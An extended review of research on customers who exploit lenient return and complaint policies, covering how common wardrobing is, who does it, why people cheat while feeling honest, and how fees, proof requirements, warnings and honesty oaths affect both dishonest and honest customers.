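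The vendors' figures still have some value. *Myopia, Customer Returns and the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (King, Dennis and Wright, 2008) reports a similar rate in an academic survey, where half of 535 women admitted to "deshopping", another word for wardrobing. But readers go wrong when they treat a share of people as a share of claims. Suppose every shopper makes ten returns a year, and 49% of shoppers make one abusive return each while the rest make none. Nearly half of all shoppers are then abusers, but only 4.9% of returns are abusive. The formula for the cost to other customers uses the share of returns.

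### Age, sex and culture

Harris (2008), in *Fraudulent Return Proclivity*, investigated which kinds of customers make fraudulent returns, which he defined as returns that customers know are against the company's rules or the law. His first study looked for links with demographic characteristics, and his second tested psychological predictors while controlling for those characteristics. The controls matter because young people, for example, might return more worn clothes than their parents due to going to more parties, not caring less about honesty. Saarijarvi and colleagues cite Harris's work among studies that found gender, age and income relevant to how people return goods.

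The evidence on sex differences is inconsistent. van Heumen (2022), in *Excuse you?*, another Radboud master's thesis, notes that Jolson found in 1974 that younger men were the most likely to make fraudulent returns, but two studies around 2000 found no difference. In van Heumen's own experiment, people read about a dispute with a car-rental company and said how likely they were to complain illegitimately. Men were more willing to do so, and women felt more uncomfortable about it. But women and highly educated people were overrepresented in the sample, and the final analysis included only 275 of the 536 people who started the survey. Women may also have been more concerned about giving a socially acceptable answer. Narvar's survey also found more wardrobing among men, but it too relied on self-reports.

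The pattern is clearer for age. In Riskified's survey, 28% of the youngest adults said they had worn an item with the tags on and returned it, compared with 4% of people over 60. The gap could partly reflect how often each group buys clothes online or how embarrassed they are to admit to wardrobing. Poverty alone can't explain the practice, because the people most likely to admit to it were at the two extremes of income, with 17% of those who earned up to $10,000 and 16% of those who earned at least $200,000 saying they had done it.

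Psychological traits may predict exploitation better than demographic ones. The University of Kentucky's *New research by UK professor explains why we lie* summarises seven studies of fraud against companies, including returns under false pretences. People with high emotional intelligence, who are good at reading and managing emotions, were better at suppressing the embarrassment that normally stops customers from cheating. Some dishonest customers would therefore be unusually pleasant to deal with, and a clerk who looks for nervousness might miss them.

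One experiment suggests that culture matters, but only under certain guarantees. In *Customer intentions to invoke service guarantees* (2014), Van Vaerenbergh, De Keyser and Larivière asked 171 people from 23 countries to imagine a problem at a hotel. They varied how well the hotel put things right and whether its guarantee was conditional. They also compared people with an individualistic outlook, who put more weight on their own goals, with people with a collectivistic outlook, who put more weight on their groups.

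Almost all participants were likely to use the guarantee if the hotel handled the problem badly. If the hotel handled it well, most were less inclined to use it, but collectivistic participants were still likely to use an unconditional guarantee. The researchers suggest that collectivistic people treat members of their own group well but are more opportunistic towards outsiders, such as the hotel.

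The study is thin evidence for such a broad claim. It split 171 people by recovery, guarantee and outlook into eight groups of about 21, and they reported only what they would do in an imaginary hotel. An unconditional guarantee may also allow a guest to claim after an apology, so claiming need not be dishonest or even opportunistic. The study classed people by their personal outlook, so it does not justify a hotel treating guests differently by nationality.

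A company's characteristics may be easier to observe than a customer's. In ten Harmsen (2017), *Is everything to your satisfaction?*, participants responded to scenarios that varied the size of a company and whether it offered a satisfaction guarantee. They complained illegitimately more often to large companies. The guarantee made them more willing to complain in general but had no significant effect on illegitimate complaining. This was another student experiment with imaginary complaints, but it gives some reason to doubt that cheats account for every increase in claims after a company introduces a guarantee.

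### Whether a few customers do most of it

Even if many people occasionally exploit a policy, a few could account for most of the cost. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A More Profitable Approach to Product Returns* argues that a retailer can identify the few customers whose abuse costs it the most from a handful of measures of what they buy and return. The analysis covered one high-end American retailer, and different measures may be useful at other retailers.

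In a Narvar survey reported by Retail Customer Experience, about 25% of respondents admitted to deliberate abuse, and almost 30% of those had done it more than once or twice. Repeat abusers were therefore about 7% of the sample and occasional ones about 18%. If the occasional abusers averaged 1.5 abusive claims each and the repeat abusers averaged ten, the repeat abusers would have made about 72% of the abusive claims. These averages are invented, but they illustrate how a minority could commit most of the abuse even when abuse is common.

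Organised fraud makes the losses even more uneven. *Consumer Perspectives on Interventions to Combat Fraudulent Product Returns* describes refunding services that carry out fraudulent returns for a fee. It also mentions a 22-year-old who allegedly took about $370,000 from Amazon by sending back packages filled with dirt. If the allegation is true, this one person cost Amazon more than the example shop would lose on 5,000 worn jackets, but would add only one to a count of dishonest customers.

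But customers don't always behave the same way from shop to shop. Appriss Retail's *Navigating ‘Good’ vs. ‘Bad’ Customers for Returns Fraud Prevention in Retail* found that, of the people who made returns to more than one of the retailers it studied, 51% were consistently profitable, 7% were unprofitable and 42% had mixed results. With so many mixed results, a retailer that refused people because of their record elsewhere would turn away some of its own good customers. A customer may also be unprofitable for innocent reasons, such as buying shoes from a brand whose sizes vary.

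### Types of complainer

Several researchers have sorted people who make illegitimate complaints into types. Reynolds and Harris used customers' own accounts to identify one-off, opportunistic, conditioned and professional complainants. Huang and Miao (2016) relied on frontline hospitality staff and identified opportunistic plotters, repetitive grumblers and occasional tyrants.

Joosten published a typology of his own in 2022, which van Heumen and Breunissen both describe. It depends on who caused the original problem, in the customer's view, and whether they did so on purpose:

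| | The company caused the problem | The customer caused the problem |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Immoral firm: the customer feels cheated and complains falsely as a last resort | Greedy customer: the customer creates a problem in order to claim |
| Not on purpose | Failing firm: the customer feels let down by an incompetent company | Opportunist: the customer takes advantage of a generous policy |

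Greedy customers exaggerate and invent the most, followed by opportunists. Customers who blame a failing firm do so the least. Breunissen reports that almost half of the illegitimate complainants in Joosten's research were of the greedy type and admitted to deceit without having suffered any failure. They make up a much smaller share of all customers.

The types are not firmly established. Bannink (2021), in *Illegitimate Complainants within Service Recovery*, tested an earlier version of the typology in which customers complained because they must, need to, want to or can. The survey data supported the first three types but not the "can" type. Joosten's later research again included customers who complain because a generous policy offers the chance, so it remains uncertain whether opportunists are a separate group.

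Each typology separates customers who set out to gain something from those who misbehave occasionally or in response to events. The typologies differ more on the company's role. Customers in two of Joosten's four types believe the company wronged them first, whereas the labels that Huang and Miao drew from staff accounts all describe a fault in the customer. This difference would be expected if customers and employees tend to blame each other.

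Joosten and Horváth object that all these schemes classify people, when the same person may complain honestly in one situation and dishonestly in another. They therefore classified complaints instead. A single Dutch file could contain a real defect, an innocent misunderstanding and an exaggeration from the same customer about the same floor.

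## Why customers exploit lenient policies

If one customer can be both honest and dishonest about the same floor, character can't fully explain exploitative claims. The simplest explanation is greed, meaning that people make such claims whenever they expect to profit. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) describes this as the standard economic view, in which a person weighs the possible gain against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment.

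Khantimirov (2015), in *Three Essays on Opportunistic Claiming Behavior in a Services Setting*, applies similar reasoning to complaints, using an earlier formula:

*expected value of a complaint = p × V*

Here *p* is the customer's estimate of the chance that the company will accept the complaint, and *V* is what the customer would then receive. If the buyer of the worn jacket sees an 80% chance of getting the $120 back, the claim has an expected value of $96. If returning the jacket is $10 worth of trouble, the claim is still worth $86 to a buyer with no further use for the jacket. The risk of punishment hardly changes this calculation. Khantimirov argues that people who make illegitimate complaints about services rarely fear punishment, because it is often unclear what compensation would be fair.

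Many people who have finished with a jacket don't try to return it, even when they would probably succeed, so greed alone doesn't explain why others do.

### Whether larger gains tempt more people

Companies often avoid offering satisfaction guarantees because they fear that customers will cheat. *Consumer cheating on service guarantees* (Wirtz and Kum, 2004) reports three studies of what makes customers cheat. In all three, the size of the possible gain made no difference, but customers who intended to buy from the company again cheated less.

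The second result is compatible with greed, because a guest who plans to keep using a hotel has more to lose if the staff become suspicious. But the guest may also feel some loyalty to the hotel, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Wirtz and Kum tested several other influences in only some of their studies. Very satisfied customers cheated less. Greed doesn't explain this, since a free night is worth as much to a happy guest as to an unhappy one. People with strong moral standards also cheated less, as did those high in self-monitoring, who adjust their behaviour to how it looks to others. The self-monitoring result suggests that customers don't want to look like cheats, although the researchers' summary mentions no effect of shame, which they also tested.

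People high in Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for personal benefit, cheated more. The size of the gain affected their cheating in some cases, depending on how easy the guarantee was to use or whether they planned to come back. For example, a manipulative guest might cheat for a large refund that takes one phone call but not for one that requires a long argument. The size of the gain may therefore affect a minority of customers even though it had no effect overall.

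It may also hide two effects that work in opposite directions. *Knocking Opportunities* (Köcher, Küsgen and Holzmüller, 2016) reports three experiments on claims after a service failure. When the damage was worth more, people were less likely to make an opportunistic claim, but the claims were larger. The paper attributes both effects to the perceived risk of claiming. For example, many people might add $10 to a claim for a $30 shirt, while only a few might add $500 to a claim for a $3,000 suitcase. Fear of a closer inspection is part of the economic calculation, so this pattern isn't evidence against greed as a motive.

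*Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) found that people lied much more often when they stood to gain more, at least when dealing with a stranger they would never meet. One student, the sender, knew how two options would divide real money between them and another student. The sender told the other student which option was better for that student, who didn't know the amounts and then chose. When a successful lie would earn the sender $1 and cost the other student $10, 17% of senders lied. When it would earn the sender $10 at the same cost to the other student, 52% lied.

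### Customers who feel unfairly treated

Wirtz and McColl-Kennedy looked at opportunistic claims after a company had let a customer down. They examined actual claims, interviewed customers in depth and ran three experiments. Customers were more opportunistic when they thought the company had treated them unfairly in any of three respects:

- **Outcome:** The compensation was too low. An airline might offer $50 for a suitcase that contained $300 of clothes.
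- **Procedure:** The process was unfair, perhaps because the airline took weeks to reply or kept asking for receipts that nobody would have saved.
- **Personal treatment:** The staff were rude or showed no interest in the problem.

The findings held across all these methods, which is reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses. Researchers can't tell from real claims what the customer believed, interviews depend on what people will admit, and experiments usually involve imaginary losses. Customers were also more opportunistic in one-off transactions than with companies they knew well, which fits Wirtz and Kum's result on repeat purchases.

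A rude clerk can lead someone to inflate a claim. According to equity theory, people compare what they put into an exchange with what they get out of it, and try to restore the balance if they have done badly. A passenger who spent a week chasing a suitcase may add $100 to the claim and think of it as payment for the week. Nobody can say exactly what a wasted week is worth, so the passenger can choose a generous figure without feeling dishonest.

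Khantimirov tested this in two scenario experiments about a passenger called Chris whose luggage didn't arrive. In the first, 136 people read that the lost items were worth about $150 and estimated how much Chris would claim. When the failure was mild, the average estimate was $158 and 19% of estimates were above $150. When it was severe, the average was $221 and 71% were above $150. Khantimirov calls the higher claims opportunistic when reporting the results, but acknowledges that claiming more than the luggage was worth doesn't prove opportunism. Someone who had to attend a job interview without their luggage may have lost more than the items were worth.

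In the second experiment, the luggage was worth $300 and the airline offered to pay up to that amount. Some of the 164 participants read that the luggage also contained a photograph of Chris's wife and children, which he carried as a good-luck charm. These participants expected a larger material gain from complaining, $355 on average compared with $191 in the other group, and thought Chris had more power to influence the airline.

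Perceived power predicted opportunistic claiming more strongly than expected gain did, with regression coefficients of 0.50 and 0.15. Perceived power is close to *p* in the formula, so people may care more about whether a claim will succeed than about how much it will pay. But Khantimirov randomised only the photograph, so some participants may have seen airlines as easy to pressure because they were already inclined to overclaim.

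The unfairness in this experiment was also mild. Participants who read about the photograph, the condition meant to be unfair, still rated the compensation as slightly fair on average. Their mean rating was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (extremely unfair) to 7 (extremely fair), compared with 5.19 in the other group.

### How people cheat and still feel honest

Plenty of people wear clothes and then return them to shops that have treated them well, so feeling wronged can't explain every exploitative claim. Mazar and colleagues propose that most people want to benefit from cheating but also want to see themselves as honest. Their theory of self-concept maintenance predicts that people will cheat a little, but stop before they have to see themselves as dishonest.

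Where that point lies depends on whether people are thinking about their moral standards at the time and how easily they can describe the act as something other than dishonesty. Mazar and colleagues give the example of taking a ten-cent pencil from a friend, which feels much better than taking ten cents from the friend's wallet to buy one. Friends borrow pencils all the time, so taking one is easier to excuse than taking the money.

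Returning a worn jacket is similar. Few customers would take $120 from the shop's till and leave a worn jacket on the counter, but many more might post the jacket back with a standard return form, because returning things is ordinary and they may not have to say on the form whether they wore it to a party.

The researchers tested the theory by paying students to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in a set of 20 grids. In the control groups, an experimenter checked the answers. Other students handed in only an answer sheet on which they had written their own scores, and kept the grids to recycle later, so they could claim any score without much risk.

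In one experiment with 207 students, those whose work the experimenter checked solved 3.3 grids on average, while those who could cheat reported 5.5. Someone interested only in money would have reported much closer to the maximum of 20. Raising the payment from 50 cents to $2 per grid didn't make students overclaim more grids. They overclaimed by 2.8 grids at the lower rate and 1.7 at the higher one, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. But they took more money at the higher rate, about $3.50 instead of $1.40. Köcher and colleagues found a similar pattern of more restraint but larger sums, and attributed it to risk. Self-image could also explain it, since overclaiming by $3.50 may feel worse than overclaiming by $1.40.

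Another experiment, with 450 students, put an extra step between the lie and the money. Some students received tokens for the grids they said they had solved and exchanged them for cash a few seconds later:

| Condition | Average number of grids |
|---|---|
| Experimenter checked the answers | 3.5 |
| Students could cheat, paid in cash | 6.2 |
| Students could cheat, paid in tokens | 9.4 |

"The Dishonesty of Honest People" reports an experiment in which people were paid for each number grid they said they had solved. When they could cheat, those paid in cash claimed an average of 2.7 extra grids, while those paid in tokens they exchanged for cash moments later claimed 5.9. The payment and the chance of getting caught were the same, so greed alone doesn't explain the difference. Refund claims also put steps between a lie and the money, such as choosing a reason from a menu or accepting store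 credit, and having an AI assistant fill in the form may add another.

A smaller experiment tested whether people noticed they were cheating. After the first round, students predicted how many grids they would solve in a second round in which cheating was impossible. Those who had been able to inflate their scores made the same prediction as those who had not, 6.3 grids on average, so they seem to have known that their earlier scores were too high. They still rated their own honesty at 79 out of 100, compared with 85 in the control group, but the difference was not significant. Other students had predicted ratings of about 32 and 68, respectively. With only 44 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in self-image, but there was no sign of the large drop that the other students expected.

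The paper also reports that students stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a large 2018 replication across many laboratories did not find this effect. The failed replication concerns moral reminders, not tokens or payment rates, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of the paper's experiments.

In the Ten Commandments experiment, students who imagined the task predicted that people with a chance to cheat would report 9.5 solved grids, but the real average was 4.2. Khantimirov asked participants about Chris instead of themselves because people are reluctant to admit to dishonesty. If people generally overestimate how much others cheat, answers about Chris may overstate dishonesty, just as answers about themselves may understate it.

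### The excuses that make a claim feel acceptable

Sykes and Matza developed neutralization theory in 1957 to explain how people reinterpret their actions so that they can break rules they otherwise accept. As ten Harmsen describes it, people find it unpleasant to act against their own standards, and certain ways of thinking protect them from blame.

The table lists Sykes and Matza's five excuses, followed by three that later researchers added. The sentences are invented examples of what a customer might tell an AI assistant.

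| Excuse | What the customer might tell the assistant |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I only wore it because my other jacket was at the cleaner's, so don't mention that." |
| Denial of injury | "They make billions. Nobody's going to miss $120." |
| Denial of the victim | "They've been overcharging me for years, so they deserve it." |
| Condemning the accuser | "Their sale prices are fake. They can't lecture me about honesty." |
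| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I need the money for my daughter's school trip." |
| Claim of normality | "Everyone does this with party clothes." |
| Balancing the books | "I've spent thousands there and never returned anything." |
| Necessity | "They ignore you unless you exaggerate, so say it's completely ruined." |

An excuse may contain a fact that matters. If the shop really did overcharge the customer, it owes them the difference, and they can ask for it openly. But the overcharge doesn't justify a false claim about the jacket. Similarly, a long record of purchases could be a good reason to make an exception, provided the customer admits to wearing the jacket. The school trip is different because the shop has no particular responsibility to pay for it.

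Companies and the media can make some of these excuses more believable. Khantimirov quotes a 2013 *Cosmopolitan* article that advised hotel guests who wanted an upgrade to tell the desk it was their anniversary or their partner's birthday. A reader who lies after reading this advice can reasonably think that other people do the same. Necessity also becomes a better excuse if a company routinely ignores polite complaints.

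The evidence that these excuses cause exploitative claims is weaker than the evidence that people use them. In theory, the customer thinks of the excuse first and then feels free to cheat. But a survey taken after the claim can't easily distinguish that customer from one who cheated for the money and found an excuse later. In ten Harmsen's experiment, the results on neutralization were the opposite of what she predicted, probably because of a flaw in the design. *The Effectiveness of Deterrence Tactics to Reduce Illegitimate Complaining* (Joosten, 2025) takes up the practical suggestion that a deterrent works better if it addresses the customer's particular excuse.

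### Whether it is easier to cheat a crowd

Denial of injury seems especially convincing when a loss is spread over many people. Returning the worn jacket costs each of the shop's other customers at most 0.07 cents, and none of them will ever know, so a customer could sincerely say that the return hurts nobody.

Ten Harmsen found that people made more illegitimate or opportunistic claims against large companies than small ones, as did Wirtz and McColl-Kennedy. Large companies usually have more owners and customers to share the loss, so this is indirect evidence that people claim more when the loss is spread widely. But large companies differ from small ones in other ways too. Ten Harmsen cites research from 1954 in which shoppers felt protective of locally owned shops but not of chains. Her own participants also expected more from a large company, so they were more easily dissatisfied when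 something went wrong. They may have claimed more because they felt let down, without thinking about who would pay.

Gneezy's experiment is better evidence that people consider how much their victim will lose. When a lie would earn a student $1 and cost another student $1, 36% lied. When the cost to the other student rose to $10, only 17% did. This restraint might largely disappear if each victim lost a fraction of a cent.

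*Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016) tested this more directly by comparing cheating a group with cheating one person. Participants cheated groups more often than individuals when the researchers described the harm as a group total. When the researchers stated how much each member would lose, the difference disappeared, and people cheated more if the loss per person was small, whether the victim was a group or an individual.

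People may find it easier to cheat a crowd because they assume that each member's share of the harm is small. Telling a customer that a refund for a jacket will cost others only 0.07 cents each would probably not discourage a dishonest claim, and might encourage it. Citing a large total may not help much either if the customer immediately divides it by a large number of people. It might be more effective to mention someone who could lose a noticeable amount, such as an honest customer who is refused a $120 refund because the shop has become suspicious.

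Cheating is probably even easier with refund claims than in these experiments. Participants who cheat a group know that it exists, but a customer returning a jacket deals only with a company. The customer may never think of the people who might later pay slightly more, and so may feel no need to excuse harming them. The company is the only victim the customer sees, and its wealth provides an excuse for cheating it. Laboratory groups are also far smaller than 100,000 people, so nobody knows whether a further increase in size matters once each person's loss is already negligible.

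### How satisfied people are after lying

An exploitative claim might be less rewarding than it looks if the customer feels bad afterwards. Wirtz and McColl-Kennedy found that neither claiming more nor claiming opportunistically made customers more satisfied with how the company handled the problem.

Anthony and Cowley (2012), in *The Labor of Lies*, found that people who lied for a material reward and got it were more satisfied than people who got the same reward by telling the truth, but liars who failed were less satisfied than truth-tellers who failed. The researchers attribute this to the concentration that lying takes. A customer who is busy keeping a story straight pays less attention to signs of how the conversation is going, so the result, good or bad, is more surprising.

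These findings aren't necessarily inconsistent. If some opportunistic claimants succeed and others fail, their average satisfaction could be about the same as everyone else's. Anthony and Cowley's result is also a reason for companies to interpret customer surveys carefully, since customers who lied successfully may be among the most satisfied. The effect might be weaker when an AI assistant handles the conversation, because the customer then puts in little of the effort that lying normally takes.

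Customers who get what they want by exaggerating may do it again. The theory of self-concept maintenance suggests that guilt won't reliably stop them, at least when the lies are small. Being refused could discourage them, or it could leave them feeling wronged and more inclined to exaggerate next time.

### How much greed explains

People also make false complaints for reasons that have little to do with money. Ten Harmsen lists motives from earlier research, including dislike of business, a wish to impress friends and enjoyment of the awkwardness a complaint creates. Some customers complain to blame a company for their own mistake. For example, a guest who forgot to ask for a wake-up call might prefer to tell an angry colleague that the hotel never made it.

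People often claim modest amounts. Khantimirov asked 102 employees at American hotels to recall a recent complaint that they considered opportunistic. The guest wanted between $20 and $100 in about 55% of these cases and between $100 and $300 in another 44%. No employee recalled a larger claim. This fits the idea that people limit their cheating to protect their self-image, but there are other explanations. Few hotel problems could plausibly justify a claim for $1,000, and a guest who demanded that much would probably have to deal with a manager.

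Scenario experiments may also understate the role of greed. Khantimirov's first group of participants each received 50 cents, whatever they said Chris would claim. An imaginary $300 payment is not very tempting, so the amount could have little effect in a scenario but a large effect in a real case. Gneezy's results, with real money, support this possibility. Mazar and colleagues also paid real money, but the amounts were small, and a student who resists a few extra dollars might not resist $500.

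Greed probably explains some customers' behaviour much better than others'. In Wirtz and Kum's study, Machiavellians responded to the size of the gain in certain situations. Joosten classified almost half of the people who complained illegitimately as the greedy type. Khantimirov found weak evidence that expected gain mattered less to people who considered morality central to their identity, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

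Greed gives most other customers a reason to cheat, but it doesn't determine whether they do. They are more likely to cheat if they feel the company has treated them badly or if they can describe the claim in a way that doesn't sound dishonest.

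## Deterrents and their effect on honest customers

Some deterrents make an exploitative claim less profitable or more likely to fail. Others make it harder for customers to cheat and still feel honest, or remove the grievance that led them to cheat. Nearly all of them also affect customers with valid claims.

A shop can easily lose more by annoying those customers than it saves. Suppose the jacket shop earns $40 a year from each of its 100,000 customers, and a deterrent would save it $175,000 a year by preventing half of its 5,000 worn-jacket returns. If the deterrent also drove away 4,375 customers, about 4.4% of them, the lost earnings would cancel the savings.

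### Fees and partial refunds

Return fees and partial refunds both reduce what a customer gets back. A $10 fee would stop only people who valued an evening in the $120 jacket at less than $10 plus the trouble of returning it. Charging the full $70 that a worn jacket costs the shop would stop many more, but few people would then risk buying a jacket they hadn't tried on.

A small charge can encourage the behaviour it is meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late, compared with a monthly fee of about $380. Late pickups at these centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 during the twelve weeks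 of the fine, and averaged about 19 in the four weeks after it was dropped. The four centres without a fine had no such increase.

The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late, so before the fine they might have worried that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as expel the child. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine led parents to believe that $2.70 was the worst that could happen. The fine may also have let parents who had been imposing on a teacher think of the extra time as a service with a price. Either change could have lasted after the fine ended.

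The study covered only ten centres, and later survey experiments did not reproduce its result. People who imagined a similar situation said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and went back to their earlier answers when it was removed. But people may not be good at predicting how a fine would make them feel.

If the effect carries over to shops, a $10 restocking fee could lead customers to think of wardrobing as a $10 rental. The shop would still lose $60 on each worn jacket, and fewer customers would feel guilty about returning one. A very large fee would probably avoid this problem, but honest customers would also have to pay it when they return something.

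Honest customers pay the same return fee as everyone else. Macy's, an American department store, charges $9.99 plus tax for return shipping unless the customer belongs to its loyalty programme, according to The Daily Upside. That would be about 8% of the price of the jacket but half the price of a $20 shirt, which would hardly be worth returning.

Even small charges can annoy customers. When Amazon began charging $1 for some returns at UPS stores, many customers suggested on social media that they would cancel their Prime membership (Fortune, 2023). Narvar's *Return Fees Are Costing You Loyal Shoppers* (2026) reports that among retailers that started charging for returns, 37% lost customers and 24% saw sales fall. Narvar sells returns software, and some of these retailers might have lost customers anyway.

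The share of merchants that charge for some returns rose six percentage points from 2024 to 2025 in the National Retail Federation's survey, according to Money (2025). Modern Retail's *‘We were getting crushed’* (2025) reports that about a third of merchants in the same survey blamed economic uncertainty for new or higher fees.

A shop can avoid penalizing honest customers by deducting money only for wear. It would refund $120 for an unworn jacket and $50 for a worn one, so a customer who wore it for an evening would pay $70. European Union law allows online sellers to make such deductions if the customer handled the goods more than was necessary to check them. The shop then has to inspect returns, and an inspector may wrongly conclude that a customer who carefully tried on the jacket at home wore it to a party.

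### Conditions and proof

Conditions limit which claims qualify, and requests for proof make false claims harder to sustain. Both work best when honest customers can meet them easily and cheats can't. For example, some clothing shops attach a large tag to the outside of a dress and accept returns only if the tag is still in place. Customers can try the dress on at home but can't easily wear it to a party. Requiring a letter explaining the return doesn't have this advantage, because cheats can write one too.

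Making claims difficult may not reduce cheating. Crisafulli and Singh (2016), in *Service guarantee as a recovery strategy*, describe Wirtz and Kum's finding that when a guarantee offered a large payout, people were less inclined to fake dissatisfaction if the guarantee was easy to use. Wirtz and Kum attributed this to customers responding to trust with honesty. A difficult procedure also discourages people with small valid claims, who may decide that the money isn't worth the effort.

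In Crisafulli and Singh's experiment, 139 British consumers imagined that a parcel with guaranteed next-day delivery arrived late. Some could claim under the guarantee by just filling in an online form, while others had to post a detailed form with proof of purchase and wait for the company to check the claim. People who faced the harder procedure did not consider the process less fair. The researchers suggest that customers are used to lengthy claims. But each of the nine groups had only about 15 people, and nobody had to find a receipt or wait for an answer, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The American and Chinese customers in Gäthke and colleagues' study did object to difficult return procedures.

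There is better evidence that customers appreciate trust. NDWorks' *‘Returnless returns’ boost brands among consumers*, from the University of Notre Dame, describes nine studies of refunds that let customers keep the product. People who got this offer were more likely to buy from the brand and say good things about it than people who had to send the product back. This was true when the company didn't ask for proof of the problem and presented the decision as specific to that customer. Deciding case by case also avoids announcing a general rule that others could exploit.

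Refunds that require neither proof nor a return are probably the easiest to abuse. Chinese online marketplaces ended them in April 2025, according to *Why letting customers keep their returns creates loyalty*, published by the International Association of Department Stores.

Requests for proof can also favour dishonest customers over honest ones. Someone who plans to wear a dress and return it has good reason to keep the receipt, tags and box. An honest customer who finds a fault after a month may have thrown them all away.

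### Warnings of detection and punishment

If warnings work, they do so by making customers think that the company will probably catch them or that the consequences will be serious. *Tactics to deter deviant consumer behavior* (Dootson, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a message can also work by contradicting the excuse that lets a customer cheat comfortably. The paper presents a theory, without data of its own, and lists seven tactics. Two of them, telling customers that they risk punishment and that they risk other people's disapproval, challenge the thought "I won't get caught". Four more each challenge a different excuse, and the seventh, an appeal to honesty, could challenge any of them.

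Joosten tested the last five tactics in 2025. The 482 Dutch participants imagined that they had rented a car in Spain from a company known for being lenient, and that they planned to invent engine trouble to get a discount. Just before making the claim, they read one of six messages. They then rated how uncomfortable they would feel about asking for the money and how certain they were to go ahead, both on scales from 1 to 5. The results cover the 402 people who correctly remembered their message:

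| Message | Excuse it challenges | Discomfort | Intention to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the keys and papers in the car (control) | None | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| All our customers have been honest | "Everyone does it" | 3.86 | 2.21 |
| False complaints break our agreement and Spanish law | "I have a right to it" | 3.93 | 2.04 |
| We are sure you are honest and will complain only if you have reason to | Any | 3.77 | 2.05 |
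| False complaints can bankrupt us, cost jobs and raise prices | "Nobody gets hurt" | 4.04 | 1.94 |
| We are a family that lives off this business | "They deserve it" | 4.16 | 1.72 |

All five messages made people more uncomfortable than the control message did. They also lowered the intention to claim, although the drop was not statistically significant for the message about honest customers.

Joosten found no support for the idea that a message should match the customer's excuse. Intention averaged 1.99 among people whose message matched their main excuse and 2.08 among those whose message didn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 71 and 41 people in the two groups, the comparison could also have missed a modest benefit from matching. Joosten concludes that the messages work because people already know that lying is wrong, and a message just before the lie makes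 this hard to ignore.

The experiment probably overstates how well the messages would work on real customers. Participants had nothing to gain from lying and rated the scenario as fairly unrealistic, at 2.37 out of 5. Leaving out people who misremembered their message may also have distorted the results, because people who read a legal notice carefully may be more conscientious than those who skim it. Only 41 people remained in the group that read about the law, compared with 86 in the group that read about honest customers.

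None of the messages mentioned detection, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threat of getting caught would have worked better. A legal warning on its own may do little. *Counteracting dishonesty strategies* (Christodoulou, Samuell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier field experiment at newspaper stands where many people took papers without paying, and a reminder that stealing is illegal had no effect. The reminder told people something they already knew and didn't raise their chance of getting caught.

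Psychologists have found that punishment works best when it is certain and immediate, as Gneezy and Rustichini note. A clerk who examines each jacket at the counter and refuses the worn ones comes much closer to this than a sign threatening prosecution. For most customers, losing the refund is probably enough of a penalty.

Joosten did not test the messages on people with honest complaints and acknowledges that such customers might feel distrusted. Those who are unsure of their facts could be the most affected. The Dutch customer with patches in the carpet couldn't tell whether it was defective, and a warning about false complaints might persuade someone in that position to put up with a real fault. A company could reduce this risk by adding that it doesn't penalise honest mistakes.

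### Moral reminders

The best-known evidence that thinking about honesty reduces cheating is the Ten Commandments experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely. Students who could cheat reported solving an average of 4.22 number grids if they had first listed books they had read in high school, and 2.77 if they had tried to recall the Commandments. Students who couldn't cheat solved about 3.1 in either case, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

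In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment using materials from the original researchers. Their main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the Commandments reported solving 0.11 more grids on average than people who had recalled books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out anything close to the original reduction of 1.45.

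Recalling the Commandments is an indirect way to encourage honesty, and more direct appeals have sometimes worked. Christodoulou and colleagues found that a message about the value of honesty at the newspaper stands raised payments, but only from 10% to 25% of the papers' price.

A specific promise seems to work better than a general appeal. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* reports a test of 21 oaths on 21,506 American and British participants, who earned money in an online game and then declared their income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective one referred specifically to reporting income from the task correctly, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). Oaths about morality or responsibility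 to others had surprisingly little effect.

A return form could therefore ask customers to confirm "I have worn this item only to try it on" instead of "The information above is correct". This would take an honest customer a few seconds. It would also be less ambiguous if an AI agent filled in the form, since to return the worn jacket the agent would have to either make a specific false statement or admit the truth.

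Companies might also tell customers that dishonest claims raise prices for other people. Christodoulou and colleagues tested this with real applicants for life insurance in Australia and New Zealand. Smoking can roughly double the price of a policy, and only about 4.5% of applicants told a financial adviser that they had smoked in the past year, although around 15% of the population smoked. The insurer later asked them again by phone. Before the question, every applicant heard a standard warning about the duty to answer accurately. Some also heard a message about other customers or about the insurer's charitable work:

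| Additional message | Applicants | Net share who changed their answer from non-smoker to smoker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,311 | 3.0% |
| False answers could raise prices for others and make insurance unaffordable for vulnerable people | 1,433 | 3.7% |
| The insurer supports young people, mental health and the environment | 1,357 | 4.4% |

The researchers call the result for the message about other customers inconclusive. They consider the message about charitable work effective, but its effect is only just statistically significant after allowing for chance variation in both groups. They suspect that applicants took the message about prices as a sign of distrust. Two official reports had also just criticised the insurance industry's conduct, so an insurer's concern for vulnerable people may have sounded hypocritical.

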